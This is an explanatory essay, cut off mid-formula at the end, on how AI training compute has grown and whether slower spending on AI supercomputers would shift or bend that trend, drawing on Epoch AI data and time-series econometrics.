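# Would slower investment in AI supercomputers change the long-run growth of training compute?

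## What is growing, and how fast?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train one artificial intelligence (AI) model. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the model that determine its output, using a large body of data until the output improves. GPT-3, a language model that the company OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, so training it took very many operations. Researchers count these operations in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point.

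From 2018 to 2024 the training compute of the largest models grew about fourfold a year, mostly because companies spent more on larger machines. That spending can slow, stall or fall. Training compute might then fall below its old path for a time and later return to it, resume its old rate of growth but stay below that path, or grow more slowly for good. Which outcome is likely depends in part on what is being measured, because "AI compute" can mean at least three different things, and they have grown at quite different rates.

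### Estimating the compute of a training run

FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP per second measures the speed of a machine. The two are as easy to confuse as they are different, and they relate to each other as distance does to speed. Someone who knows what hardware a developer used, and for how long, can multiply four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of one chip × utilisation × training time

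Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips reach in practice. It falls well short of 100 percent because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) puts the peak speed of xAI's Colossus supercomputer in Memphis at 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second in March 2025, when it had 200,000 chips. If a developer ran all of Colossus for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) at an assumed utilisation of 40 percent, the run would use roughly 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

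The other route goes through the model and its data:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. When a language model processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. In training, working out how to change that parameter takes about four more operations, for a total of about six. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens, so training took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10²³, floating-point operations (FLOP). If a model uses only some of its parameters on each token, the calculation counts only those.

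Both routes need facts that developers increasingly withhold. Epoch AI, a research organisation that compiles much of the public data on AI computing, had this problem when it searched for all models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. It selected candidates that scored at least as well on tests as the weakest models known to exceed that threshold, but for several of them it found too little information to estimate training compute directly. Published figures for recent models are therefore rough and could easily be off by a factor of two.

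### Why exponential growth makes a straight line

If a quantity starts at C₀ and multiplies by the growth factor g every year, then after t years it stands at C₀ × gᵗ. On an ordinary chart this curve hugs the floor for years and then shoots up. On a logarithmic scale equal distances stand for equal multiples, so that the step from 10²³ to 10²⁴ is as tall as the step from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. A quantity that multiplies by the same number every year climbs the same distance every year, and the curve becomes a straight line:

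log C(t) = log C₀ + t × log g

The slope of the line is the growth rate. If growth resumes at the old rate after a delay, it follows a second line parallel to the first and below it. A lasting fall in the growth rate bends the line to a shallower slope.

A quantity that grows by a factor of g each year doubles every 12 × log 2 / log g months. The doubling time is about nine months at 2.5x a year, six months at 4x, and just over five months at 5x. Small differences in the growth factor compound over time. Six years of growth multiply a quantity by about 4,100 at 4x a year and by about 15,600 at 5x.

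### The largest training runs

The first of the three series follows individual models. Sevilla and Roldán of Epoch AI (2024) used Epoch's database of notable models, which includes models that are highly cited, set a record on a recognised test, have historical importance or have many users. They defined frontier models as those among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. A line fitted to the logarithms of these models' training compute shows growth of 4.2x a year after 2018, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3.6x to 4.9x. The data run to May 2024.

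That number depends on which models the fit includes. It leaves out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing programs that spent most of their compute on simulated games. Including them lowers the rate since 2018 to 3.3x. Changing how many models count as the frontier has a much smaller effect. Sevilla and Roldán acknowledge that the database is incomplete, and they recommend "4-5x/year" as a summary instead of any single decimal.

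The figure of 5x a year that some sources cite does not contradict the 4.2x, because it covers only language models and starts in 2020. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard last updated on 5 November 2026, still gives 5x. Elsewhere, Epoch AI gives a 90 percent confidence interval of 4x to 6x, which includes 4.2x.

One can test the trend by starting from GPT-3 and extending a line of 4x a year to the release dates of later models. Sevilla and Roldán did this for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. The table adds two later xAI models, Grok 3 and Grok 4. Grok 3 was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and Grok 4 was still the largest known training run on Epoch AI's site in July 2026.

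| Model | Developer | Release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | On a line of 4x a year from GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | starting point |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1 × 10²⁵ |
| Gemini Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | above 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ (arithmetic) |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²⁶ (arithmetic) |

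From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the record for training compute rose about 1,700-fold in a little over five years, which works out to 4.3x a year. So the trend held at least until the middle of 2025.

After that, public estimates run out. Most leading models are closed, meaning that their developers offer them as a service without releasing the models themselves. There is no estimate of training compute for the closed frontier models of 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2, on Epoch AI's dashboard, in the recent entries of its *Data Insights* or among the ten newest items of its *Our latest work*, which run to 3 December 2026. Epoch AI notes in a May 2026 newsletter, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), that data on closed frontier models are limited after early 2025. The dashboard's 5x growth rate covers the whole period since 2020 and is therefore weak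 evidence about the last eighteen months of it.

If the old trend had continued, the largest training run of December 2026 would use between 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP (4x a year from GPT-3) and 10²⁸ FLOP (5x a year) (arithmetic). Public estimates neither confirm nor rule out that a run of this size has taken place. If growth had already slowed in 2026, the published model data would not show it, so evidence for the most recent period has to come from hardware.

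### The speed of the leading AI supercomputers

An AI supercomputer is a large group of AI chips on one site that can train one model together. Pilz and colleagues, a team from Georgetown University, Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, compiled data on about 500 such systems from 2019 to early 2025. They used company announcements, the Top500 list of the world's fastest computers and Epoch's model database. They included only systems that, when they started running, had at least 1 percent of the speed of the leading system at that time. Among the 57 systems that ranked in the world's top ten when they first ran, speed grew 2.5x a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.4x to 2.7x.

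The narrow interval reflects only how well a line fits the systems in the dataset, which holds an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Coverage is better for the systems that matter most for training, since the dataset includes about half of those behind the 25 largest known training runs. Secretive owners remain a problem, and the team singles out Google as one that rarely publicises its own installations.

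Colossus in March 2025 was more than 50 times as fast as Summit, the scientific machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that led in 2019. Comparing these two record holders gives growth of only about 1.9x a year. The fitted rate, 2.5x, is higher because Summit and a few other early machines were much faster than the others of their time. Pilz and colleagues point out that the owners of these early machines used them mainly for scientific research, not for large training runs. For the machines that matter here, 2.5x is probably the better description, though it depends on the starting point chosen.

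Speed in this series also means advertised peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, which stores each number in 16 binary digits. Chips calculate faster with shorter numbers, so the series leaves out any speed developers gained over the same years by moving from 32-bit to 16-bit and partly to 8-bit formats. Training runs have also lengthened by about 1.4x a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, which is one reason training compute can grow 4.2x a year on machines whose speed grows 2.5x.

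More recent figures cover whole data center sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* compiles data from satellite images and permits, and in September 2026 its main database covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of global AI compute. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the most common AI chip in 2023 and 2024. In June 2026 Epoch AI reported that the record for computing power at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. That works out to about 3.3x a year.

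Colossus held that record in September 2024 with 100,000 H100-equivalents. A campus that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, reached 300,000 in June 2025, and Meta's Prometheus reached 760,000 in May 2026. According to Epoch AI, the largest known site in November 2026 was Colossus 2, also in Memphis, with 1.5 million. The largest sites in China are far smaller. Epoch AI estimated in November that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, which works out to roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents.

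The faster record is only weak evidence of an acceleration over the 2.5x of the earlier study, because the new series is short and tracks the single leader rather than the top ten. The size of a site is also an imperfect guide to the size of a training run, because a site with several tenants need never devote all its chips to one model. Epoch AI lists three users for Colossus 2, for example (SpaceXAI, Cursor and Anthropic). The site data do show that the largest installations were still growing fast in the months for which there are no estimates for the leading closed models.

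### The world's stock of AI chips

The third series counts all the AI chips in the world, whatever they are used for. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates how many chips the main designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) have delivered, and converts each type into H100-equivalents by its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. A Google TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s. Chip companies seldom publish unit sales, so Epoch AI estimates those of Nvidia, the largest seller, from its revenue and chip prices.

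Coverage is much broader than for supercomputers, since these five designers account for the large majority of global AI compute. Precision is modest, with most 90 percent intervals spanning a factor of about two, and the estimates for Amazon's chips are the least certain. The count does not explicitly adjust for retired chips, and it includes chips not yet switched on. Chips awaiting use can be a sizable share of the total when it grows this fast. Epoch AI thinks that perhaps 12 to 16 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were in operation.

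In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that this stock of compute had grown about 3.3x a year since 2022. Quarterly additions of chips to the stock grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when demand surged after the release of ChatGPT, and have grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs that this growth is slowing further, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips.

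When the growth of additions slows from one steady rate to another, the stock keeps growing faster than the additions for a while and gradually settles at their growth rate. The stock has grown by an average of 3.3x a year since 2022 and grew about 3x in 2025, which fits that pattern. So does the 2.6x growth in computing capacity over one year that Epoch AI reported in November 2026. Based on present sales, the stock should grow by about 2.5x a year from here.

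A single training run uses a small part of this stock. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI could use about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than any other developer by its median estimates, though Google DeepMind may have had as many. That is about a tenth of the chips then in operation, using the higher of the two estimates above (arithmetic). OpenAI used about half of this computing power for research and training and the other half to run its products. Its computing power quadrupled in 2025, while the world's tripled. Training compute can grow faster than the world's stock of chips for some years, as long as the leading developers keep increasing their share of the chips or the share of their own chips that they use for one run.

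## How much of the growth has come from higher spending?

A developer must spend more to buy or rent a larger share of the world's AI chips. But training runs can also grow in other ways. Chips have become cheaper for the speed they offer, engineers can use more of each chip's capacity, and a developer can train for longer on the same machine. The effect of slower spending on the growth of training compute depends on how much growth these other sources can supply.

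### Putting money into the formula

Besides counting chips, one can find the peak speed of a machine by multiplying its price by the speed that one dollar buys. This brings money into the formula for training compute:

training compute = hardware spending × price-performance × utilisation × training time

Hardware spending here means the purchase price of the machine the developer uses for training. Price-performance is the machine's peak speed per dollar of hardware. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the hardware of Colossus had cost about $7 billion by March 2025. That works out to roughly 2.9 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second for each dollar.

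A supercomputer's performance is spending multiplied by price-performance, so the growth factors of the two multiply as well. If spending doubles in a year in which price-performance rises by 30 percent, the new machine is 2 × 1.3 = 2.6 times as fast as the old one. The logarithms of these factors add, so each factor's share of the growth is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the total growth factor.

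The formula works for trends only if the largest run uses a steady share of the largest machine. That share seems to have been roughly steady. Between 2019 and 2025, the computing speed needed for the largest runs grew 3.4x a year, while the speed of the leading company machines grew 3.0x a year. Pilz and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two rates.

The same team finds that hardware cost grew 1.9x a year after inflation (90 percent confidence interval 1.8x to 2.1x) for the leading machines across all owners, whose speed grew 2.5x a year. Dividing 2.5 by 1.9 gives growth of about 1.3x a year in price-performance, or speed per dollar. A line fitted directly to price-performance gives a similar 1.36x. Higher spending therefore accounts for about 70 percent of the growth in speed on a logarithmic scale, and better price-performance for about 30 percent.

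The cost data are much rougher than the speed data. Few companies publish what they paid, so Pilz and colleagues mostly multiply the number of chips by a public price, add the cost of servers and networking, and subtract an assumed discount of 15 percent. They think the result for a single machine could be wrong by a factor of three. The growth rate is more reliable, because an error that stays the same from year to year cancels out. An error that changes over time would still affect it. If the typical discount had risen from nothing to 30 percent over six years, for example, cost would have grown about 1.8x a year instead of 1.9x (arithmetic).

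The estimates also leave out buildings and power supply, which Pilz and colleagues put at about $10 billion per gigawatt. The power needs of the leading machines grew 2.0x a year, about as fast as hardware cost, so including buildings and power supply would raise the level of spending but hardly change its growth rate.

### Why counting chips gives a different answer

Pilz and colleagues also divide the 2.5x into growth in the number of chips in a leading machine, which was 1.6x a year, and growth in the speed of each chip, which was also 1.6x. Newer chips cost more, so the growth in speed per chip reflects higher spending as well as better technology.

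If the number of chips grows 1.6x a year and the total bill grows 1.9x, the cost per chip (including its share of the servers and networking) must grow about 1.2x a year. Speed per chip grows 1.6x a year, so a factor of about 1.2 of that gain came from paying more per chip and the remaining factor of 1.3 came from getting more speed per dollar (all calculated from the growth rates). A developer with a flat budget would still get a faster machine each year, but with about 16 percent fewer chips.

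Epoch AI estimates that, in training runs since 2018, the number of chips has grown 1.7x a year, the speed of each chip 1.4x and the training time 1.5x. By this breakdown, the number of chips accounts for about 40 percent of the growth in training compute. Higher spending must account for a larger share, because part of the gain in chip speed came from using more expensive chips.

### What longer runs add

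Training compute has grown 4.2x a year. The performance of leading machines across all owners grew 2.5x a year and the length of training runs grew 1.4x a year, which together give only 3.5x. But companies carried out nearly all of the largest training runs, and the performance of their leading machines grew faster, at 2.7x a year in 16-bit arithmetic. Companies also gained from the move to shorter number formats. Counting each company machine at its fastest format raises growth to 3.0x a year, and multiplying this by 1.4 for longer runs gives the observed 4.2x.

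The table below splits that 4.2x into its parts. The growth factors for spending and price-performance come from Pilz and colleagues and cover company machines in 16-bit arithmetic. The contribution of shorter formats and all the shares were calculated for this table.

| Source of growth | Growth factor per year | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware spending | 2.06x | 50% |
| Price-performance in 16-bit arithmetic | 1.33x | 20% |
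| Shorter number formats | 1.1x | 7% |
| Longer training time | 1.4x | 23% |
| Together | 4.2x | 100% |

The table has no row for utilisation. Epoch AI found that utilisation grew about 1.1x a year, but it had data on only 22 models and left utilisation out of its own breakdown. Utilisation could not contribute for long anyway, because a developer that now reaches 40 percent of peak speed can multiply that by at most 2.5. Shorter number formats have a similar limit, since a number needs some digits to be useful, and Pilz and colleagues do not claim that the move to shorter formats will continue.

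Spending is thus by far the largest single source of the growth, though it directly accounts for only half of the total. Longer runs also cost more, because they keep an expensive machine from other work. An earlier study by Cottier and colleagues, which Pilz and colleagues cite, included the cost of the chips for the time each run used them, plus research staff pay. It found that the cost of the largest runs grew 2.4x a year. By that measure, spending accounts for about 60 percent of the growth in training compute (calculated from the growth rates). Epoch AI likewise attributes most of the growth since 2010 to increased spending.

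### Why runs cannot keep getting longer

There is an economic argument that training runs stop being worthwhile beyond a certain length. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, consider a developer with a fixed budget who wants a finished model by a given date. Starting early leaves more time for training. Starting late means better chips for the same money. If price-performance improves at a continuous rate g per year, a run of length L that starts later by a small amount of time loses a fraction 1/L of its compute per unit of delay and gains g. The two balance when

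L = 1 / g

Price-performance growth of 1.32x a year corresponds to g = 0.28, which makes the best length for a training run about 3.6 years. If the end date is fixed, delaying the start of a five-year run by a month loses 1.7 percent of the training time but buys chips with 2.3 percent better price-performance, so the developer gets more compute by waiting. For a two-year run, the same delay loses 4.2 percent of the training time, which is more than the better chips make up for, so the developer should start at once (arithmetic).

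Hardware progress alone therefore sets a very loose limit on the length of a training run. Algorithmic progress makes the limit much tighter, because developers more or less commit to a training method at the start, and those who start later can use a better one. Epoch AI later updated the calculation using an estimate that algorithmic progress multiplies the value of a given amount of compute by 3 each year, while price-performance grows by 1.35x. The combined growth rate is g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.4, which reduces the best length to 8.6 months. The confidence interval runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months, mainly because the pace of algorithmic progress is uncertain.

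If training time grows 1.4x a year, Epoch AI expects it to reach this limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Training runs could then lengthen by only about 15 percent after December 2026 on the central estimate, or 2.5-fold on the latest date in the interval (calculated from the growth rate and these dates).

Few developers are likely to choose their dates by solving for L. Sevilla and colleagues reply that they don't need to, because a developer that trains for much longer than the best length will lose out to one that started later with better tools. Some of the assumptions are shakier. New chips come in generations rather than continuously, so a developer that waits a month often gets nothing better. A developer can also use its chips for the next model once a run ends, and one that rents has reason to train briefly on very many chips close to the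 deadline. These points cast doubt on the exact figure, but the last two make long runs less attractive. If run length did keep growing 1.4x a year, the largest runs would last about 16 months by 2030, according to Pilz and colleagues. It seems safer to expect growth from longer runs to fade within a few years than to count on it.

When it does, training compute will grow more slowly even if budgets rise exactly as before, unless developers make up for it with more chips. Epoch AI mentions two ways to do so, building machines faster and spreading a run over several sites. Both take more money. With run length fixed and no further gain from number formats, growth of 4x a year requires spending on the training machine to grow about 3.1x a year instead of 2x (arithmetic). That appears within reach at present, judging by total spending on compute, which Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November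 2026 to be growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI.

### Four paths for spending

The figures above make it possible to work out what different budgets would do to a trend of 4x a year. In round numbers, the old trend consists of

4 = 2 (spending) × 1.3 (price-performance) × 1.1 (number formats) × 1.4 (run length)

The table covers four paths for spending on each new leading machine. Spending keeps doubling every year, grows by only 1.5x a year, stays flat, or halves once and then resumes doubling. For each path, the table gives two figures for the growth of training compute, one assuming that number formats and run length keep contributing and one assuming that both have stopped. The shortfall is the factor by which training compute would fall below the 4x line after five years. All entries are arithmetic and assume price-performance growth of 1.3x, although lower spending might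 itself slow the improvement of chips.

| Spending on the leading machine | Growth, all sources continue | Growth, formats and run length stop | Shortfall after five years, all sources continue | Shortfall after five years, formats and run length stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps doubling every year | 4x | 2.6x | none | 9-fold |
| Grows 1.5x a year | 3x | 2x | 4-fold | 36-fold |
| Stays flat | 2x | 1.3x | 32-fold | 280-fold |
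| Halves once, then doubles every year | 4x | 2.6x | 2-fold | 17-fold |

If companies keep paying the same record price for each new machine, annual growth in training compute drops immediately from 4x to 2x, even though no one has cut spending. If training runs also stop getting longer and number formats stop getting shorter, the only remaining source of growth is cheaper computing, at about 1.3x a year. Training compute then doubles about every two and a half years instead of every six months.

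Now compare the one-time halving. It looks like a crisis when it happens, but training compute ends up on a line parallel to the old one and half as high. That is one doubling, so the halving costs six months of trend. Training compute would get back to its earlier level in those six months, while the budget itself would need a full year to do so. (If the trend were only 2.6x a year, the same cut would cost about nine months.)

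The halved budget catches up with the flat one after one year and then moves ahead. Even a 90 percent cut would put training compute only about 20 months behind its trend if spending then went back to doubling every year, and that budget would overtake a flat one in a little over three years (arithmetic). Such a recovery is hardly realistic, but it shows that the slope of the trend depends on how fast spending grows, while the level of spending only shifts the line up or down. If spending grows by a factor of h each year instead of 2, after t years it falls short of the doubling trend by a factor of (2/h)ᵗ, which keeps growing as long as h is below 2. After a one-time halving followed by renewed doubling, the shortfall stays at a factor of 2.

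This is why spending growth of 1.5x a year leaves training compute further behind its old trend after five years than a one-time halving of spending does. It is also why continuing the old trend requires ever larger sums. Pilz and colleagues calculate that at past growth rates, the hardware for the leading supercomputer of June 2030 would cost about $200 billion, nearly 30 times as much as the hardware for Colossus.

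A stall in spending would slightly offset its own effect on training compute by making longer training runs worthwhile. A developer whose budget is growing has an extra reason to start a run later, because it can then run a better algorithm on many more chips. A flat budget removes that reason. At the rates that Sevilla and colleagues used in 2022, the best run length is 10.2 months for a developer that keeps adding new chips as its budget grows, and 1.2 years for one whose budget stays flat. The second is about 1.4 times the first, a difference equal to one year's growth in run length at the old pace (arithmetic). A developer can make this gain only once, so it would delay the slowdown a little without changing the growth rate afterwards.

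### Machines whose budgets grew more slowly

If spending matters as much as the formula implies, machines whose owners raised their budgets slowly should have fallen behind. Pilz and colleagues offer such a comparison. From 2019 to March 2025, the speed of the leading company machines grew 2.7x a year, while that of the leading government and university machines grew 1.9x. If the true rates were the same, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 2 percent of the time.

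The difference in spending growth is large enough to explain why public machines fell behind those owned by companies. Hardware cost grew about 2.1x a year for companies and only about 1.3x to 1.4x for public owners. Dividing growth in speed by growth in cost gives price-performance growth of roughly 1.3x a year for companies and 1.4x for public owners, so worse value for money does not explain why public machines fell behind. In March 2025, the fastest known public machine, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had 22 percent of the speed of Colossus.

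El Capitan also comes close to an example of flat spending. It cost about $600 million, as did Frontier, the Oak Ridge machine that preceded it by about two and a half years, but it is about three times as fast. That works out to a 1.5x to 1.6x increase per year in speed for the same money, somewhat better than the 1.3x in the table. This is a rough check at best, because it compares only one pair of machines with rounded prices, and national laboratories often get large discounts.

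The Top500 list, which ranks computers by their speed on linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic, provides a much longer record. Benhari and colleagues, whom Pilz and colleagues cite, found that the speed of the top machine grew 1.45x a year from 1994 to 2023, or by a factor of nearly 50,000 over 29 years. At 4x a year, training compute would grow by the same factor in less than eight years. Governments paid for most of the Top500 machines and raised their budgets slowly. Pilz and colleagues give this as one reason why the top machine's speed grew more slowly than that of the AI supercomputers.

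Neither comparison can prove that money caused the difference. Pilz and colleagues also attribute the slow growth of the Top500 leader to the general-purpose processors that machines on the list long used. Designers of AI chips improved speed faster because they could concentrate on the few operations that AI needs. The Top500 figure also describes a single machine in 64-bit arithmetic over three decades, while the AI figures describe ten or so machines in 16-bit arithmetic over six years. So budgets don't explain the whole gap between 1.45x and 2.5x.

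Public and company machines are a closer match, since their owners bought in the same years and partly from the same suppliers. But they still differ in more than spending. Public laboratories need machines for many kinds of science, and they had the largest systems at the start of the period, so companies had more catching up to do. The data also cover public machines better than company ones.

Spending and success are also hard to separate, because larger machines produced better AI products, which attracted users and investors, who paid for still larger machines. Pilz and colleagues describe the growth of AI supercomputers as both a result of investment and a cause of it. The formula implies that companies would have had smaller machines if they had spent more slowly, but the comparisons do not show what else would have been different. Public laboratories bought their chips in a market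 where company demand was rising fast, so their record cannot show how quickly chips would have improved without that demand.

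## What separates a temporary departure from a changed trend?

Training compute could take any of four paths after a slowdown, including the parallel line that follows a one-time budget cut and the shallower line that follows a flat budget.

In a full catch-up, growth runs faster than the old rate until training compute is back on its old trend line. In a level shift, growth returns to the old rate but goes no higher, so the gap below that line stays the same size. In a slope change, growth stays below the old rate and the gap keeps widening. The remaining possibility is that growth stops at a ceiling, for example because nobody can raise more money for a single machine.

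Suppose that training compute has been growing 4x a year and then stands still for two years. The table shows compute relative to its level at the start of the standstill, which is set to 1. In the catch-up case, compute is back on its original trend at the end of year five. In the slope-change case, it grows 2x a year after the standstill. In the ceiling case, it can't rise above 16 times the starting level. All entries are calculated from these assumptions.

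| End of year | Old trend without a slowdown | Full catch-up | Level shift | Slope change | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 64 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 256 | 102 | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 64 | 8 | 16 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 65,536 | 256 | 16 |

After the level shift, training compute is 16-fold below the old trend in both year five and year ten. After the slope change, the gap grows from 128-fold to about 4,100-fold over the same five years. Early figures can mislead because the ceiling path is identical to the level shift up to year four. In year five, the ceiling path is still above the slope change, which overtakes it in year seven.

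Full catch-up is also demanding, because training compute would have to grow about tenfold a year for three years to return to its old trend line by year five. At 8x a year after the standstill, catching up would take four years, and at 5x a year it would take more than twelve (arithmetic).

The word "temporary" can describe both full catch-up and a level shift, although the two outcomes differ 16-fold in this example. In a level shift, growth is slow for only two years, but training compute never returns to its old path. A report in year five that growth was back to 4x a year would be correct, even though training compute would still be at one sixteenth of that path.

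The level shift delays every later training compute milestone by two years. The slope change causes a growing delay. Training compute reaches 1,024 in year 12 instead of year 5, seven years late, and reaches the old trend's year-ten level twelve years late (arithmetic).

### A fixed line, a random walk and a broken line

Statisticians have models that correspond to these paths. Let yₜ be the logarithm of training compute in year t, and let b be the logarithm of the old growth factor. If the series fluctuates around a fixed line, then

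yₜ = a + b × t + zₜ

where zₜ is the deviation from the line. Such a series is trend-stationary, which means that its deviations fade and leave the line itself unchanged. A simple rule for how they fade is

zₜ = φ × zₜ₋₁ + eₜ

Here eₜ is the new shock in year t, and φ is the share of last year's deviation that carries over. With φ at 0.5, the 16-fold gap after the standstill shrinks to 4-fold after one year, 2-fold after two and 1.4-fold after three. This is catch-up, though it slows as the gap closes. With φ at 0.9, the series also returns to its trend line eventually, but the gap is still 7.5-fold after three years.

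If φ is exactly 1, nothing fades. The series is then a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + b + eₜ

Starting from y₀ and adding up the years gives

yₜ = y₀ + b × t + (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₜ)

The sum in brackets contains every shock since the start at full size. Stock and Watson (1988) explain in *Variable Trends in Economic Time Series* that a random change in one period becomes the new base for growth in the next. The two years without growth are two negative shocks, and the expected path after them is the level shift. Later positive shocks might return the series to its old line, but in this model they are no more likely after a bad year than after a good one. Because φ is 1, economists say the series has a unit root.

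The third model is a broken line. Let Dₜ be 0 up to the year T of the break and 1 afterwards. A change in level and a change in slope then look like this:

yₜ = a + b × t + k × Dₜ + zₜ

yₜ = a + b × t + c × (t − T) × Dₜ + zₜ

In a slowdown, k or c is negative. If c equals −b, the line is flat after the break, meaning the series has already reached a ceiling. The deviations zₜ fade just as they do around a fixed line. Campbell and Perron (1991), in *Pitfalls and Opportunities*, call the rare events that change the line "big shocks" and those that occur every period "regular shocks".

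Both a random walk and a broken trend line can produce a level shift. The effects of an ordinary bad year last in a random walk but fade around a broken trend line.

Real series can also fall between trend-stationary and a random walk. Campbell and Mankiw, whom Campbell and Perron cite, measure persistence as the long-run effect of a shock divided by its immediate effect. This ratio is 0 for a trend-stationary series and 1 for a random walk. At a ratio of 0.5 on a log scale, a 16-fold gap would shrink to 4-fold and stay there (own calculation). If the ratio exceeds 1, the series falls further behind after the initial shock.

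### The dispute over national output

Economists worked out most of the distinction between a temporary departure and a changed trend while debating recessions. They had traditionally treated recessions and booms as temporary departures from a fixed trend in national output, so a recession this year would not change a forecast of output ten years ahead.

The standard way to check this is to remove a fitted line from the data and estimate how the deviations change:

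zₜ − zₜ₋₁ = π × zₜ₋₁ + eₜ

Here π is φ − 1. If π is negative, a series below its line tends to rise back towards it. If π is zero, the series is a random walk and has no such tendency. The test assumes that π is zero and rejects that assumption only if the data clearly contradict it.

In *Trends and random walks in macroeconomic time series*, Nelson and Plosser (1982) applied this kind of test to 14 annual series with 60 to 100 years of data. According to Stock and Watson, Nelson and Plosser could not reject a random walk for any series except the unemployment rate, including output, wages, prices, money and asset prices. This cast doubt on whether economists could separate a smooth trend from a passing business cycle.

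Stock and Watson show how wrong a forecaster can be by extending a past trend. They fitted one straight line to American output per person in the 1950s and another to the 1960s, then extended both to 1987. The two forecasts were far from each other and from actual output, and the error bands around the lines did not reliably show the range of outcomes.

Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, replied that the test was misleading. If a series fluctuates around a trend line that has broken once, the standard test fails to reject a random walk even though the ordinary fluctuations fade. Perron built tests that allow for one break. When he allowed for a drop in level at the crash of 1929, he could reject a random walk for 11 of Nelson and Plosser's 14 series. He could also reject it for quarterly American output since the Second World War by allowing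 for a change in slope at the oil price shock of 1973. In his account, only these two events had lasting effects.

A single break in a trend can be mistaken for a random walk, even in data with no random fluctuations. In one example, 21 yearly observations grow exactly 4x a year, except for two years without growth in the middle. A straight line fitted to their logarithms has a slope of 3.3x a year, which is wrong for all 20 intervals. The observations lie above this line for six consecutive years before the standstill and below it for six consecutive years afterwards. Deviations that last this long look like shocks that never fade. Estimating φ from them gives about 0.78, and with so few observations the standard test cannot rule out a value of 1 (arithmetic).

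More data do not always help. Campbell and Perron explain that if the analyst ignores a change in slope, the chance of correctly rejecting a random walk falls to zero as the series gets longer. An analyst who ignores a change in level will still reach the right answer with a long enough series, but a larger change makes it harder to detect that the ordinary fluctuations fade.

Perron's result depends on the assumption, which he states openly, that the events of 1929 and 1973 came from outside the process that produces ordinary fluctuations. This assumption favors his result, because moving the largest shock in a random walk into the trend makes the remaining shocks look more temporary. It may be reasonable for a worldwide depression, but the data alone cannot justify it.

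The dispute matters less for a large cut in AI spending, because neither view gives a reason to expect full catch-up after a very large shock. Nelson and Plosser argue that shocks to output generally have lasting effects, while Perron argues that most fade but the two largest did not. Still, American output grew only about 3 percent a year in the decades that Stock and Watson studied, so it is a distant analogy for training compute, which quadruples every year.

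The dispute had no clear winner. In *Trends and Random Walks in Macroeconomic Time Series*, Rudebusch (1992) re-examined the same series and found that the fixed line and the random walk imply very different persistence, but he could not determine from the tests which model was right. Campbell and Perron give a general reason: for any trend-stationary series of limited length, there is a unit-root series that behaves almost identically over that period, because its permanent component can be arbitrarily small. In *Unit Roots in Real GNP*, Christiano and Eichenbaum (1989) conclude that we do not know whether real GNP has a unit root, and that it may not matter.

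Data covering a longer period helps most in distinguishing a temporary departure from a changed trend. Campbell and Perron note that using monthly instead of yearly figures for the same period adds very little, since a slow return to trend takes years to observe. But a longer period is also more likely to contain a break. The fourfold growth of training compute since 2018 covers less than a decade, and economists disagreed about output even with 60 to 100 years of data.

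### Forecasts for 53 technologies

When individual series are short, researchers can study many of them together. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected cost data for 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. These include transistors, computer memory, solar modules, beer and polystyrene. Many of the series have only 15 or 20 yearly values, too few to test each one for a unit root.

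Farmer and Lafond model the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, giving each technology its own growth rate and amount of noise. They test the model by hindcasting, which means forecasting from past dates using only the data up to then. For each technology and each possible starting year, they average the five most recent yearly changes and extend that growth rate up to 20 years ahead. Each forecast starts from the latest cost, even if that cost is off an older trend line. This gives 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

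If costs follow a random walk, the expected squared error should grow with the horizon τ (the number of years ahead) in proportion to

τ + τ² / m

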